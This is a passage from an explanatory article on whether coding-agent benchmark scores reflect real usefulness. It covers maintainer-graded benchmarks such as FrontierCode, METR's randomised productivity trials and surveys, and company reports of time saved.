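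Some of the rejected changes didn't work properly, which is unsurprising given that SWE-ABS's stronger tests rejected a fifth of passing fixes. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on nearly the same number of tasks (60, 61 and 63), but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a change after review. The study used a single scaffold, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints. METR also found that test scores were rising 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but that result is weak. With only the leading models included, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

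### Building the judgement into the benchmark

The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode to measure what maintainers would accept, without having to ask them about every change. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write its 150 tasks and the grading criteria for each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet before anyone would merge it. A change that fails a blocker scores 0, and any other change gets a weighted share of the points for all the criteria it meets.

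Hidden tests check whether the code works. The agent must also write its own tests, which have to fail on the old code to show that they detect the problem. Another check flags changes to files the agent had no reason to touch, and a language model grades readability and style. On complex tasks, a language model also adapts the hidden tests to the names the agent has chosen. This should prevent correct solutions from failing because the tests are too narrow, as happened on SWE-bench.

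One task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, so a test of the program's behaviour would pass. But if a developer later changed where the function sends its output, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution failed.

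The maintainers set the grading standard in advance, so Cognition can score any number of models against it. In this respect FrontierCode is closer to SQuAD than to a code review. SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote their questions in minutes, however, while the maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, or more than 6,000 hours in all. The model judge can still make mistakes. Cognition reports 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-bench Pro, but it keeps the tasks private to prevent leaks, so outsiders can't easily check. Cognition also sells a coding agent and ranks its own models on the benchmark. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

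In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison. The score combines how often an agent clears the blockers with how many points it then earns, so 49.1% is not the share of Fable's changes that were ready to merge. An agent that clears the blockers on 60% of tasks and then earns 82% of the points gets about the same score as one that clears them on 49% and earns every point. The first agent would give a maintainer more usable changes, but they would be less clean. Cognition's original announcement reported the pass rate separately, which is more useful to a maintainer.

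In GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, professionals compare a model's deliverable, such as a legal document or a spreadsheet, with one by an experienced colleague, without knowing which is which. This suits work with no single correct result, but grading each new model means paying the professionals again. The result is again a percentage, the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. It doesn't distinguish losing deliverables that needed a small correction from those that would have caused harm. METR suspects that its warning about SWE-bench also applies to GDPval-AA, a version that uses a model judge.

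### Effects on developers' work

Even perfect grading of an agent's output wouldn't show how much time the agent saves, because people also spend time instructing it and correcting its work. To measure the total effect, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from projects on which they had worked for five years on average. Chance then decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, mostly using the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet when they were allowed AI. The measure was

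change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval: 2% to 39%). The raw times showed a 34% slowdown, but the tasks with AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' advance estimates, and the 19% figure adjusts for this. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

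When the trial took place, leading models could already solve roughly half of SWE-bench Verified, so a reader of the leaderboard might well have expected AI to save time. The trial doesn't show that AI slows down programmers in general, because these developers knew their projects extremely well and the projects were large, with strict standards. Becker and colleagues think both contributed to the slowdown, and say their results are consistent with large time savings on new projects or unfamiliar code.

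In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR believes the true savings were probably larger.

The trial missed much of the work on which AI helps most, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this problem worse. Time was also harder to measure, since developers often did something else while an agent worked.

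Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's impressions. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold gain in speed but median gains of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR expects answers about speed to overstate the benefit, because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

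### The case for trusting the scores

Someone who trusts benchmarks could answer that usefulness has risen along with scores. Anthropic relays a report from the payments company Stripe, which tested Claude Fable 5 on a codebase of 50 million lines. According to Stripe, the model took one day to make a codebase-wide change that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. This is a customer's account in a product announcement, and companies leave failures out of such announcements. But even if the estimate were several times too high, the saving would still be large, and no agent could have delivered a saving of that kind when the first METR trial began.

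Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates that coding agents have at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. In a similar analysis, Epoch AI points out that engineers without AI would have built less or built differently, so the time they would have needed to write the same code by hand is an upper limit on the time saved.

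Code quality may be catching up as well. The best score on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks was 34.3% in June 2026, and by October Cognition listed 54.6% on the corresponding part of version 1.1. The versions differ, so the exact gain is uncertain, but agents are improving on criteria that ordinary tests leave out.

These cases support the broad claim that large gains on benchmarks over a year or two have gone with large gains in use. They don't give a way to convert a score into hours saved, and the METR studies show how badly a direct conversion can fail. They also don't show that the top agent on a leaderboard will be more useful than the one in third place. The trials can't show that either, because they compared work with and without AI, not one agent with another.

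A trial that compared agents would be hard to run. In METR's second trial, the confidence interval for the 47 new developers was 24 percentage points wide. Narrowing it to 6 points would take about 16 times as much data, and newer versions of both agents would probably be out before the trial ended. METR's review of SWE-bench changes had the same problem when it was published in March 2026, because the newest model it covered was from September 2025. A company with a shortlist can get a quicker answer by giving each agent the same sample of the company's past tasks and having its reviewers judge the results without knowing which agent produced them.
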